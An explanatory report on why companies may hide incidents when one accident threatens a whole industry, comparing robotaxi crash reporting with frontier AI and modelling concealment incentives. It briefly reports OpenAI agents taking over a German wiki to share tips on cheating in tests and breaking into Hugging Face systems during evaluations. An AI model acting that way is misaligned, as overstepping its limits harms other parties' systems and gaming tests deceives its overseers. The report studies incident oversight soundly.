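# Incentives to conceal AI incidents when one event threatens an entire industry

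## What incident reporting is and why one accident can endanger an industry

Incident reporting means telling a regulator, an industry body or the public when a product has caused harm, nearly caused it, or done something its maker did not allow. Usually the company whose product went wrong has to make the report. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise sent the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a crash report that left out that its driverless car had dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after hitting her. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise first included the dragging in a report it filed a month after the crash. In 2026 the AI developer OpenAI did not disclose for weeks that a large group of its agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had taken over a German wiki and used it to share tips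 on cheating in tests. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after the Reuters journalists Seetharaman and Satter made it public in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or acted outside the limits set by its developer or operator. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Not everyone separates the two this way. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) count near misses as incidents and define incidents purely by their effects. They also note that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The definition matters for a case like the wiki, where nobody was physically harmed and the site was largely dormant. Whether anything reportable happened is debatable if only harm counts, but there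 is little doubt that it did if acting outside set limits also counts.

Wei and Heim also trace how an incident develops. A braking fault in a robotaxi's software is a hazard. Driving the car on a public street with that fault counts as a situation. If the car then fails to brake and a pedestrian jumps clear, that is a near miss. If the car hits her, that is a harm event. Requiring reports earlier in this chain means a regulator can learn more before anyone gets hurt, but it also makes companies disclose more that nobody else would have noticed.

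Sector-wide fragility is the degree to which one company's incident can damage the whole industry's licence to operate, its funding or the public's trust in it. The most obvious way this happens is through regulation, when officials alarmed by one company write rules that bind all of them. California offers a partial example. In November 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger transport, put new reporting duties on all robotaxi operators. Teslarati's *California regulators add new reporting requirements for self-driving cars* linked the decision to an accident with a pedestrian in autumn 2023, but the CPUC had started the work that May, according to Highways News's *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements*, which weakens the link. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) offers a clearer example. Its April 2026 rules let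 it shrink any company's fleet, much as it had once negotiated a cut with Cruise alone, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing.

In AI, too, the wiki story prompted demands that extended well beyond OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quoted Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, who wanted broader disclosure laws to catch the next incident "regardless of which company it originates from". Pat Ryan, a Democratic congressman, promised hearings if his party won the House.

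Cruise's rivals survived all of this. Waymo, its main competitor, was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California by September 2025. One company's incident can in principle help or hurt its rivals, and this effect is called a spillover.

A company can have a reason to conceal an incident even if it ignores the effect on its industry. In October 2021, a test car of the self-driving company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. After the accident report, the DMV swiftly revoked the company's permit. A chain of tiny rounding errors had switched off the driving software, and the recall covered three vehicles. Pony.ai had its permit back by late 2022, now with a safety driver on board. The decision to report is more complicated when one accident can threaten a whole industry, because a company that reports may hurt its rivals as well as itself, while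 one caught hiding an incident may damage the industry more than the accident would have.

### Four ways a report fails to arrive

Concealment is knowingly keeping an incident, or a material fact about it, from those entitled to know, by silence, omission or delay. Underreporting is the gap between the incidents companies should have reported and those they did, whatever the cause. Much underreporting involves no bad faith, so it is a mistake to equate the two, as people often do.

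Sometimes a company doesn't report an accident because it never looked for one. Many cars with driver assistance record little about whether the system was on, and some cannot send what they record. Because the cars are privately owned, the manufacturer may not hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to its 2021 order on crashes involving automation, lists these gaps and notes that a manufacturer with good remote data may report more crashes than one with poor data simply because it learns of more of them. These gaps are usually unintentional, but a company that would rather not know about accidents can design a car, or a test environment, that doesn't log them. The order does little to discourage this, because it requires companies to report new information they receive but not to gather more.

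A company may also see an event but not classify it as reportable. OpenAI classified the wiki episode as "misalignment", a system's failure to follow human intentions, and called it similar to cases it had already disclosed. It also argued that the industry had no clear standard for disclosing such cases and conceded, as CTech reported, that the industry needed to become more transparent. Vehicle companies have misclassified systems too. Some told NHTSA that a driverless system was engaged when it was driver assistance, and others did the reverse. Because the errors went in both directions, they look more like confusion than deliberate misreporting. Intent is hardest to judge in this kind of failure, because the regulator receives no report whether the company read a vague rule honestly or in the way that suited it.

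Whether a report is late depends on when the reporting period begins. NHTSA counts from when a company receives notice of a crash, so a manufacturer that learns of one after three months and reports it the next day is on time. Outsiders often can't check whether a report was on time. The European Commission confirmed in September 2026 that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki but would not say when the report had arrived. A delay may be caused by slow paperwork, and it is concealment only if the company held the report back on purpose, for example to get past a permit decision or a funding round first.

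The remaining failure is a report that arrives on time but omits a material fact. This too can be unintentional, because companies must file with NHTSA before they have verified what happened, and the agency accepts that first reports will be incomplete. Cruise's omission was worse because it was made knowingly. NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both of its first two reports. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company later admitted to prosecutors that it had provided a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Oddly, Cruise had given NHTSA a video of the dragging on the same day it filed the first report.

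An outsider can rarely tell which of these happened from the missing report alone. It helps to have an independent record, which is evidence of the incident that the reporting company does not control, such as a police report or a victim's logs. The wiki's public edit history happened to be one. Outside researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, and about half of the accounts had names that pointed to OpenAI. Such records raise the detection probability, the chance that an unreported incident is discovered another way.

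### The parts of a reporting rule

A reporting rule has to specify who reports, what triggers a report, how soon it is due, who receives it, who else can read it, what happens to those who don't comply, and what protection those who report get. NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order, since amended three times, is a convenient example because it covers nearly all of these in a few pages.

Regulators differ in whom they ask to report incidents. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* requires reports from the manufacturers and operators on an attached list, but not from car owners or independent dealers. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight separate voluntary programmes for pilots, flight attendants, technicians and other aviation workers, on the theory that different people see different parts of the same failure.

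The reporting trigger is the set of facts that obliges a company to file a report. NHTSA's trigger requires both that the automation was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and that the crash had an outcome such as an injury or an air bag deployment. A company can leave incidents outside the trigger unreported without breaking a rule. Driverless cars that froze in San Francisco traffic, some for minutes and some for hours, fell outside the DMV's reporting rules until April 2026, and the department learned of them from social media and the news. The CPUC's November 2024 reporting rules already covered stopped vehicles as well as collisions, Teslarati reported. San Francisco's transport authority had a list of emergency calls about such stops, but the list probably covered only a fraction of them, since few people are on the street late at night to notice a stalled car and fewer still would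 think to call 9-1-1.

A reporting deadline specifies how long a company has to report and what event starts that period. In 2023, NHTSA gave companies one calendar day from notice of a crash. Since June 2025, they have had five days for the most severe crashes and have reported less severe ones monthly. NHTSA kept notice as the starting point when it renewed the reporting scheme in May 2026. A short deadline gets the regulator an earlier but less detailed report, so it makes sense only with a duty to update.

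An incident report may go to an agency that can punish the reporter or to a body that only collects lessons. Whether to publish it is a separate choice. NHTSA releases its crash data monthly, but a company may ask it to withhold three fields as confidential business information, including the narrative, the free-text account of what happened. Cruise left the dragging out of that field. Under the law behind the order, each day a company fails to comply is a separate violation, so the longer it fails to report, the larger the penalty it faces.

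Protecting those who report incidents conflicts with holding them accountable. A safe harbour is a rule that shields a company or person who reports promptly from some penalties, or from having the report used against them. Wei and Heim, who compared reporting systems in nine American industries from nuclear power to pesticides, distinguish two goals for such systems, learning from failures and holding someone to account for them. They found that few systems pursue both, because the goals call for opposite designs. People won't voluntarily report directly to a regulator if they expect a fine. Wei and Heim suggest building a separate system for each goal, but this means running a second system and deciding what may pass between the two.

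### Robotaxis and frontier AI

Engineers sort driving automation into levels. At Level 2, which is driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed while a human watches the road the whole time. From Level 3 up, the system does the driving. A Level 3 car still needs someone in the driver's seat to take over when prompted. A Level 4 car, such as a Waymo robotaxi, needs no one as long as it stays within set conditions, and a Level 5 car would drive itself anywhere. California does not treat Level 2 cars as autonomous or require autonomous vehicle permits for them, according to CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Policies, Processes, and Rules*. The distinction affects reporting as well as safety. A robotaxi company typically owns the car and its cameras and can see a crash within minutes, while a carmaker has sold the car and may not hear about the crash at all.

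Three agencies regulate self-driving cars in California. NHTSA looks for safety defects nationwide, uses the Standing General Order to learn where to look, and can have unsafe vehicles fixed or taken off the road. The DMV decides whether a self-driving car may use California's roads. A 2012 state law allowed testing, and DMV rules followed in 2014 for cars with a test driver and in 2018 for cars without one. The CPUC decides whether the company may carry passengers. In 2018 it started pilot programmes in which rides had to be free, and in 2020 it created programmes that allow fares, according to CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. A company needs a DMV permit to get one from the CPUC, so trouble with the DMV can shut down its whole business.

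Until 2026, the California DMV had no formal penalty short of suspending or revoking a permit, a power it used against only two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise. This gave companies a reason to leave details out of crash reports, since full disclosure could, at least in theory, lose them their permits. The April 2026 rules add intermediate steps, including limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather conditions (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

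A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Many of its incidents happen inside the company, because that is where a new model first gets difficult tasks and room to act. The wiki agents were working on evaluation tasks that OpenAI had set, as were the OpenAI agents that broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Often no customer or police officer is present during such a test, and the developer owns the logs that hold the fullest account of what went wrong. Outsiders could learn about these two cases in large part because they affected other people's systems.

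Robotaxis make a useful comparison for three reasons. The industry is young, and the CPUC still called it nascent in 2018. It needs public permission to operate, which officials can withdraw after a single accident. And its companies have had to report crashes to a federal regulator since June 2021, two years before China adopted its reporting mandate for generative AI and three years before the EU adopted its AI Act. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with such a mandate for general-purpose AI. The robotaxi record is therefore long enough to show how companies behave under a reporting duty when one accident can threaten the whole industry. The comparison is weakest on detection, because a crash on a city street leaves a damaged car and often a witness, while a failed test on a company's own servers may leave neither.

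## When a company gains by hiding an incident

Suppose a company learns of an incident that nobody outside has noticed. It can report the incident and take the loss now, or say nothing and hope the incident stays hidden. A simple model with hypothetical dollar figures illustrates what affects this choice.

Let B be the company's loss once the incident becomes public, counting fines, lawsuits, lost customers and suspended permits. Let q be the detection probability if the company keeps quiet. Let P be the extra loss if people also learn that the company hid it. Reporting costs B for certain. Hiding costs nothing if the secret holds and B + P if it doesn't, which averages out at q(B + P). So hiding pays when

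B > q(B + P)

or, put as a limit on the penalty, when

P < B(1 − q)/q.

If B is $100 million, the extra loss needed to make reporting the cheaper choice depends heavily on q:

| Chance that a hidden incident comes out (q) | Extra loss needed (P) |
|---|---|
| 5% | $1,900 million |
| 20% | $400 million |
| 50% | $100 million |
| 90% | about $11 million |
| 99% | about $1 million |

The reverse of the last row also holds. If the penalty for a cover-up is only an extra $1 million, the company gains by hiding unless q is above 99%. But no penalty works if q is zero, and a penalty can't take more than the company has. A startup worth $200 million can lose no more from a $400 million penalty than from a $200 million one. For small companies, and for incidents that leave few traces, better detection therefore does more to deter concealment than a bigger fine.

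### Lighter penalties for those who report

The legal scholars Kaplow and Shavell (1994) derived the same test from the regulator's side in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. In their model, someone who has caused harm can report it and pay a sanction r, or stay silent and face a larger sanction s with probability p. They report only if r is at most p × s. In the terms used above, r is B, s is B + P and p is q.

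Kaplow and Shavell advise setting r, the penalty for a reported incident, at or slightly below p × s, the chance that a hidden incident is discovered times the penalty if it is. If a hidden incident would bring a $500 million penalty and has a 20% chance of being discovered, someone who reports it should pay $100 million. Causing harm then costs as much on average as it did before, so nobody has less reason to be careful. But the regulator no longer has to track down the people who report, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one, which benefits anyone who dislikes risk. Kaplow and Shavell also prove that some investigation is always worth paying for in such a scheme, because nobody would have a reason to report if p were zero.

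American law already includes penalties like P. Under the hazardous-waste statute CERCLA, failing to report a release can bring fines or prison in addition to any penalty for the release itself. Hit-and-run laws generally make it a crime for a driver not to report an accident.

The scheme fits incident reporting less neatly than it fits a simple fine, because a regulator controls only part of B. If $20 million of the $100 million is a fine and the rest comes from customers leaving and politicians reacting, waiving the fine for companies that report lowers the cost of reporting to $80 million, while hiding still costs q(100 + P). At q = 0.2, the necessary P falls from $400 million to $300 million, which is a large reduction for a $20 million waiver but still leaves a very large penalty. At q = 0.9, the waiver is enough by itself. Keeping a report confidential could reduce B by more than any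 waiver, but it would leave the public uninformed. A safe harbour can also be too generous. Once r falls below p × s, causing harm and confessing costs less than it used to, and some people will take less care.

### Why silence does not give a company away

In the model, outsiders learn nothing from a company's silence. This assumption needs defending because it contradicts two well-known economics papers. By the reasoning in those papers, outsiders who know that companies with bad news keep quiet should assume that a quiet company has bad news.

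Imagine ten companies that had different numbers of incidents last year, from zero to nine. Each can prove its number or say nothing, but none can lie. If they all keep quiet, outsiders assume the average, 4.5, for each of them, so companies with four or fewer gain by publishing. The companies still silent then average seven, so those with five and six publish as well. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the company with nine incidents is silent, and outsiders can infer its number.

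Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gave the example of a seller with seven apples in a box. The seller will say "at least seven", because a buyer who hears "at least six" will pay for only six. Buyers therefore conclude that a box with no label is empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gave a short general proof for what he called persuasion games, such as a salesman trying to persuade a customer or a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he never accepts a valuation below the true one. Buyers who understand his motives are right on average, so they can't overvalue the product either, and whatever he reports reveals its true value.

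Grossman showed that a law requiring disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying if the seller can't lie, checking costs nothing, and buyers know that the seller has the information. Under these strong assumptions, mandatory incident reporting would be pointless. Milgrom pointed out that his own version lets the buyer verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which no outsider can verify about a company's incidents.

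He also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer rightly assumes that the rest are no better. A company that writes up a few incidents for a busy regulator has the same reason to pick the mild ones, but here too the regulator can infer that the rest are no milder only if it knows they exist.

The accounting paper *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers a theory of why managers withhold bad news. Investors often can't tell whether a manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with none by staying silent. Managers who really have no news can't prove it.

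Suppose, as an invented example, that companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and three quarters of companies have tested their products well enough to know their own score. Outsiders can't tell which companies have tested. Unravelling then stops partway. Companies that know they score above 33 publish, the others keep quiet, and outsiders assume a silent company scores 33 on average. That estimate is correct because half the silent companies haven't tested and average 50, while the other half are hiding scores that average about 17. If 96% of companies have tested, the cutoff for publishing drops to about 17, and it reaches zero only when everybody knows that everybody has tested.

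Silence hides an incident even better, because companies that report no incident usually haven't had one. Dye was also writing about news that moves a company's share price without changing its future earnings. An incident report can affect both because it may lead to fines and lost business, so a company has more reason to withhold it than Dye's managers had.

Outside evidence that there is something to report weakens the cover. Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, found that the cutoff for withholding falls steadily as investors become more likely to know whether the company has received information, even if they don't know what the information is. By the same reasoning, a police log showing that a crash took place, or a record showing that a developer ran a particular test, puts pressure on a company to disclose even if it contains no details. *Disclosing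 to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) also found that public information can lead managers to disclose more, contrary to the common intuition that it would replace what they disclose. Unreliable outside news complicates this. *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2024) modelled managers who must decide whether to disclose before they know what the news will be, and where that news may be fake. It found no equilibrium in which each manager follows a fixed rule about when to disclose.

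A rival's report can also be outside evidence, because once one company admits to a problem that its competitors probably share, their silence looks worse. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) describes how other banks announced their bad loans to developing countries after Citibank announced its own, and how waste companies followed Chambers Development in writing off similar costs. The first report in an industry is therefore the hardest to get, and the other companies have a reason to hope that nobody makes it.

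### How fragility can push either way

So far B has covered every kind of loss. To account for the industry's fragility, we can split it into B = b + s, where b is what the company would lose in an industry that one incident couldn't threaten, and s is the company's share of the industry's losses, for instance from a moratorium or a hurried law. A cover-up also hurts the industry, so P = P0 + ks, where P0 is the company's own penalty for hiding the incident and k is the damage the cover-up adds for the industry, relative to the damage from the incident. If k is 1, the cover-up doubles the industry's loss.

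When s grows by a dollar, reporting costs a dollar more. Hiding costs q(1 + k) dollars more on average, because the company bears the extra loss only if the secret comes out, which has probability q, but that loss is then larger by a factor of 1 + k. More fragility therefore favours hiding if q(1 + k) is less than 1, and disclosure if it is more than 1.

If a company's b and P0 are both $100 million and q is 50%, then in a sturdy industry reporting costs $100 million and hiding costs the same on average, so the company has no reason to prefer either. In a fragile industry where s is $40 million, reporting costs $140 million. Hiding costs $130 million on average if k is 0.5, so the company hides. If k is 2, hiding costs $160 million on average, so the company reports. Fragility adds a certain cost to reporting and a larger cost to hiding that the company bears only if it is caught. Which effect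 is stronger depends on how likely exposure is and how much angrier people get about a cover-up than about an accident.

If a hidden incident has a 90% chance of coming out (q = 90%), fragility favours disclosure once a cover-up would add more than about a ninth to the industry's loss. At q = 20%, the cover-up would have to add more than four times the industry's loss. So fragility may well lead an industry to report more if its accidents happen on public streets, but may lead it to report less if they happen on private servers.

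The size of k depends on what people conclude about the other companies when one gets caught. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) explains why they would conclude anything. A collective reputation exists because outsiders see some of what members do and fill in the rest from the group's average. If outsiders could see each member's past perfectly, the group's reputation would tell them nothing new, and if they could see none of it, no member would have a reason to protect the group's name.

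In his model, an employer offers a worker either a valuable task that a cheat can badly damage or a less valuable task that carries less risk. Some workers never cheat, some always do, and the rest weigh the gain from cheating today against better offers later. Employers discover only some past cheating, so they also judge a worker by how workers in general behave. This can leave a society stuck with either widespread honesty or widespread cheating. Employers trust anyone not known to have cheated when most people are honest, so a clean record is worth keeping. But if most people cheat, employers distrust even workers with clean records, and those workers gain little by staying honest.

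A single bad period can turn the first condition into the second. Those who cheated now have tainted records and less to lose by cheating again. Employers become wary of everybody, including newcomers who have done nothing wrong, so the newcomers gain little from being honest. The suspicion therefore persists after the original cheaters leave. In the model, a brief crackdown has no lasting effect because restoring trust takes a minimum number of clean periods. Tirole presented this as an example, not a general law. Levin's *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation* (2009) found similar persistence in a version with random shocks, where a group can keep a good reputation as conditions worsen or a bad one as they improve.

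For a young industry, the valuable task is something like broad permission to operate, and the safer task is a small fleet or a restricted release. If one exposed cover-up leads officials to move every company from the first to the second for years, k is large, which would give companies a strong reason to report. But Tirole's bad condition weakens that reason. If officials already assume that everyone hides incidents, an honest report earns no trust and another exposed cover-up surprises nobody, so P shrinks and companies gain by hiding incidents more often.

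### Why rivals want both silence and scrutiny

The company with the incident counts only its own share of the damage. Suppose it is one of five equal companies, and its $40 million share is part of a $200 million industry loss. Its four rivals lose the other $160 million if the incident becomes public. With q at 50% and k at 0.5, a hidden incident costs them only $120 million on average. They would prefer that it stay hidden, unless what they could learn from a report, such as a fault to fix in their own products, is worth more than $40 million to them. With k at 2, the hidden incident costs them $240 million on average, and they want it reported even if they learn nothing from it.

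The company may hide the incident anyway. If its own loss b rises to $200 million while P0 stays at $100 million and k at 2, reporting costs it $240 million and hiding costs it $210 million. Hiding therefore saves the company $30 million but costs its rivals $80 million on average.

American courts offer the rivals little help. Allenbach and Zeckhauser (2026), in *The Shaping of Information Flow in Law and Life*, call such losses reputational externalities and note that courts typically give no remedy when a group is large or chooses its own members. When a book insulted the staff of the department store Neiman-Marcus, the store's nine models could sue for defamation, but its 382 saleswomen could not. The accountants at Arthur Andersen brought no claim against their colleagues or employer after the firm collapsed because of its work for Enron.

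King, Lenox and Barnett (2002) call this the "reputation commons problem". Every company in an industry benefits from the industry's good name but bears only part of the damage it does to that name. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, give several reasons why people blame the whole industry for one company's accident: the companies use similar technology, outsiders lack the knowledge to tell them apart, and extreme events weigh too heavily in people's impression of a group. Being better than average offers little protection. Nike, Gap and Starbucks all suffered in campaigns against their industries despite offering better working conditions than their peers, and activists may even prefer to target responsible companies because those companies give in more readily. A company with an honest reporting record could attract pressure in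 the same way.

*Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies* argues that industry reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, meaning that its quality depends on the worst contributor. If so, careful companies gain little from their care as long as even one other company is hiding something.

Rivals can respond by policing one another or by promoting the industry's image together, and promoting its image is much easier. Chemical companies in the United States started the Responsible Care programme in 1989 to try to repair their industry's reputation (Lenox, 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*). The programme relied on members' own reports and could not expel anyone. According to Yue and Ingram, companies in more polluting branches of the industry were more likely to join, and the programme did not reduce its members' pollution.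 Membership of such a scheme helps a company with something to hide look responsible.

Yue and Ingram's main example, the New York Clearing House Association, worked much better. Banks in the city founded it in 1853 to settle payments with one another. In a panic, depositors who couldn't tell sound banks from weak ones withdrew their money from both, so every member could be hurt by another's weakness. The association made members report their condition every week, could audit their books at any time, and could suspend or expel a bank that refused to share the burden in a crisis. Citing their earlier study, Yue and Ingram report that membership cut a bank's failure rate by 56%, after accounting for the possibility that safer banks were more likely to join.

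But these favourable conditions were unusual. The association had 50 to 60 members in one city, all able to judge each other's assets, and they already needed it for daily business. It also excluded the trust companies that competed with banks, and its refusal to rescue them made the panic of 1907 much worse. Frontier AI developers are few enough to watch each other, much as nuclear power operators do. But Yue and Ingram observe that modern antitrust law stops an industry body from directly controlling and punishing its members, and rivals often distrust whoever proposes the rules. After a sweatshop was discovered in El Monte in 1995, Californian clothing companies tried to form an alliance against sweatshops but failed because competitors suspected a trick.

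Even when rivals police each other effectively, their interests differ from the public's. A group that discovers a member's incident can punish the member privately and tell nobody outside. *Sustaining Group Reputation* reports an experiment designed to separate the effects of information sharing and punishment within groups. A group can use either to protect its shared reputation without informing a regulator.

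### The reward for not looking

All of this assumes that the company knows about the incident, but often it can choose whether to find out. If the law requires companies to report only the incidents they know about, not looking for incidents is a third option, and in theory the best one for the company.

If B is again $100 million and q is 20%, but the regulator has raised P to $500 million, reporting costs $100 million and hiding costs an average of $120 million. A company that knows about the incident therefore reports it. But a company that never looked cannot have concealed anything, so it loses only B if the incident comes out by another route, an average loss of $20 million. A tougher penalty for concealment moves companies from hiding to reporting only if they have already looked, and it gives the rest another reason to leave their logs switched off.

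Real companies do look for faults, because a fault they miss will hurt them again and engineers need the data to improve the product. Those benefits may outweigh the $80 million that ignorance saves in this example if the fault is a recurring braking problem, but may not if it is a rare lapse in an internal test.

Allenbach and Zeckhauser call this strategic information asceticism, which means refusing cheap and useful information so that others can't get it and use it against you. In their example, a clean-energy company can run a trial for a city before bidding on a contract. Without the trial, its expected payoff is 125. A trial whose results stay private raises this to about 129. But if a competitor can obtain the results under a public-records law, the payoff drops to about 112, because the competitor bids exactly when the market looks good. The company therefore runs the trial only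 if it is at least 77% sure of keeping the results to itself. The harm in this example comes from a competitor rather than a regulator, but the same reasoning applies, and a company may be better off without information that others can demand.

How well ignorance protects a company depends on the liability rule, and they distinguish four:

- Under strict liability, knowledge is irrelevant. Some environmental laws make a landowner clean up hazardous waste whether or not the owner knew about it, so staying ignorant brings no legal benefit.
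- If liability requires actual knowledge, ignorance is a shield, even when it is deliberate. The federal offence of making false statements, for example, covers only those made "knowingly and willfully".
- Negligence asks what a reasonable person would have found out. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because they had not fitted the radios that would have warned them.
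- The doctrine of wilful blindness treats people as knowing something if they strongly suspected it and avoided confirming it. It applies only if someone can prove the suspicion.

NHTSA's crash-reporting order is closest to the actual-knowledge rule because it imposes no duty to look for incidents. In the model, for looking and reporting to be as cheap as ignorance at q = 20%, a company caught not having looked would have to lose roughly an extra $400 million, the same as for outright concealment. Regulators rarely treat a missing log as seriously as a hidden one, and a court seems unlikely to do so without a clear prior duty to keep the log. Such a duty also has a benefit the model omits, which is that an inspector can check whether a company keeps logs before anything has gone wrong, without having to prove what anybody knew.

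### The view from inside the company

The decision to hide an incident is made by people within the company, whose B and q differ from the company's. The survey *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) lists the relation between a principal and an agent, and imperfect knowledge of the odds and size of a penalty, among the complications of the basic theory, and both matter here.

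A manager responsible for a failed test may gain by hiding it even when her company would lose. The company might lose $100 million by reporting the failure and, with P at $200 million and q at 50%, an average of $150 million by hiding it, so its shareholders want it reported. But the manager expects to lose her job if the incident comes out, now or later, and the company would pay any penalty for the cover-up. Her personal P is therefore zero, and she gains by hiding the incident whenever q is below 100%. Tirole made a related point about car workers, who guard their employer's reputation because they fear dismissal, not because one bad car will noticeably reduce demand. The fear that makes employees careful also keeps them quiet after an incident, unless they face a personal penalty for hiding it or the company visibly spares those who speak up.

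Time has a similar effect. If a hidden incident has a 5% chance of coming out each year, the chance over ten years is about 40%. Someone who plans to stay for the decade would prefer reporting if P were above about $150 million, while for someone who expects to leave after a year, P would have to be above $1,900 million. The chance of exposure is also about 40% if ten employees know about the incident and each has a 5% chance of talking. A manager who wants to hide an incident therefore has a reason to tell few colleagues, even those who could fix the problem.

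The incentive to hide an incident may be strongest just before a share sale. Bad news then lowers the price of every new share, which raises B. Owners who intend to sell also care mostly about whether the incident becomes public before they sell. Suppose it is 90% likely to become public eventually but only 20% likely to do so before the sale. The P needed to make them report rises from $11 million to $400 million, because most of the later loss falls on whoever bought the shares. Lawsuits by those buyers can shift some of the loss back to the sellers. How much depends on whether the sellers expect a court to find that they knew about the incident, which gives them another reason not to investigate closely in the months before a sale.

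Lawyers can tip the decision either way. They know the penalties for false statements, so they may draw attention to P when managers had not thought about it. They also know that a victim's lawyer will quote an honest report against the company, which raises B. A cautious lawyer may then suggest a report that is accurate as far as it goes. Allenbach and Zeckhauser call misleading people with true statements paltering, and they illustrate its appeal with an imaginary cholesterol pill. A plain account of the trial results earns the maker $1 million. An advertisement featuring two unusually successful patients earns $5 million, with a 10% chance of a $5 million fine, for an average of $4.5 million. An outright lie earns $7 million but has an 80% chance of a $10 million fine, so it loses $1 million on average. Paltering earns more than lying because it is harder to catch and the penalties are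 milder. But the penalties are not always mild, as Cruise found after filing an incomplete crash report.

Managers may also misjudge q because they don't know what records exist outside the company. The German wiki's edit history was public the whole time, whatever anyone at OpenAI expected. A decision to wait is also harder to reverse than it looks. A company that reports after six months of silence has to explain the delay, so it loses B plus some of P, while the chance of being found out may have fallen as evidence became harder to find. Tirole's cheats similarly have less to gain from honesty once they have cheated. A company that meant only to postpone a report until after a permit decision can find, once it has the permit, that it would lose more by reporting than it would have at the start.

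## Whether one company's accident harms its rivals

The model was based on the assumption that one company's accident costs its rivals money. Economists have tested this mostly with event studies, which compare a company's share returns after an event with the returns investors would otherwise have expected. Researchers estimate the expected returns from how the shares moved with the market during an ordinary period. Suppose a rival's shares normally rise 0.8% when the market rises 1%. If the market rises 1% on the day after an accident and the shares fall 1.2%, the difference, called the abnormal return, is −2%. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over several days to get the total effect, and average over many companies to cancel out much of the unrelated news.

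Share prices reflect expectations, so they can fall long before a regulator writes any new rule, but this also makes them hard to interpret. A 1% fall could mean a small but certain cost or a one-in-fifty chance of losing half the company's value, and only the second resembles the fear that one accident could destroy an industry. Share-price studies also leave out unlisted companies and detect little when the affected business is a small part of a conglomerate. Because an accident hits every rival on the same date, fifty falling share prices provide much less evidence than fifty independent observations would. *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster* (Kalra, Henderson and Raines, 1995) lists this clustering of dates among the difficulties of such studies.

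### Reactors and chemical plants

In March 1979 a reactor failed at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983) report in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* that cancelled plants, tighter safety rules and delays in certifying finished reactors followed over the next few years. Aktar (2005) summarises their share price results for 83 electric utilities in *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island*. Five weeks after the accident, the utilities' shares had fallen 4% on average. The fall was 6.6% for utilities with at least 20% nuclear capacity and 6.9% for those running reactors from Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built the failed one.

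Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983), in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, found almost no effect on rivals. They followed 17 nuclear and 28 non-nuclear utilities for 60 weeks before and after the accident, and only the plant's owner, General Public Utilities, showed a persistent loss. The long window probably explains much of the disagreement. The nuclear group's weekly returns had a standard deviation of about 2% after the accident, so over 60 weeks chance could easily move the total by 15%, enough to hide a loss of 4% to 7%. Even the owner's loss was no longer statistically significant once Chen and colleagues allowed for changes in how its shares moved with the market, although the company had cut its dividend and warned of bankruptcy. Returns became about twice as volatile for both groups, while the market became only slightly more volatile.

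Some of the bad news came later. *Investor perceptions of nuclear power* found that nuclear utilities lost ground to non-nuclear ones three times between 1978 and 1982. One of those drops came in summer 1980, when investors realised that cleaning up after such an accident could cost more than $1 billion and that insurance would not cover all of it.

An accident can hurt companies that have little in common with the one responsible. The Soviet reactor that failed at Chernobyl in April 1986 used graphite to slow its neutrons, whereas almost all American reactors used water. Yet Aktar found that 99 American utilities lost 2.1% on average over three days, more than $7 billion in all. The losses varied widely:

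| American utilities, by nuclear exposure | Abnormal return after Chernobyl |
|---|---|
| No nuclear capacity | −0.2% (indistinguishable from zero) |
| Under 20% nuclear | −1.6% |
| 20–40% nuclear | −1.9% |
| Over 40% nuclear | −2.6% |
| Nuclear plant under construction | −4.5% |
| Already in trouble with regulators | −5.6% |

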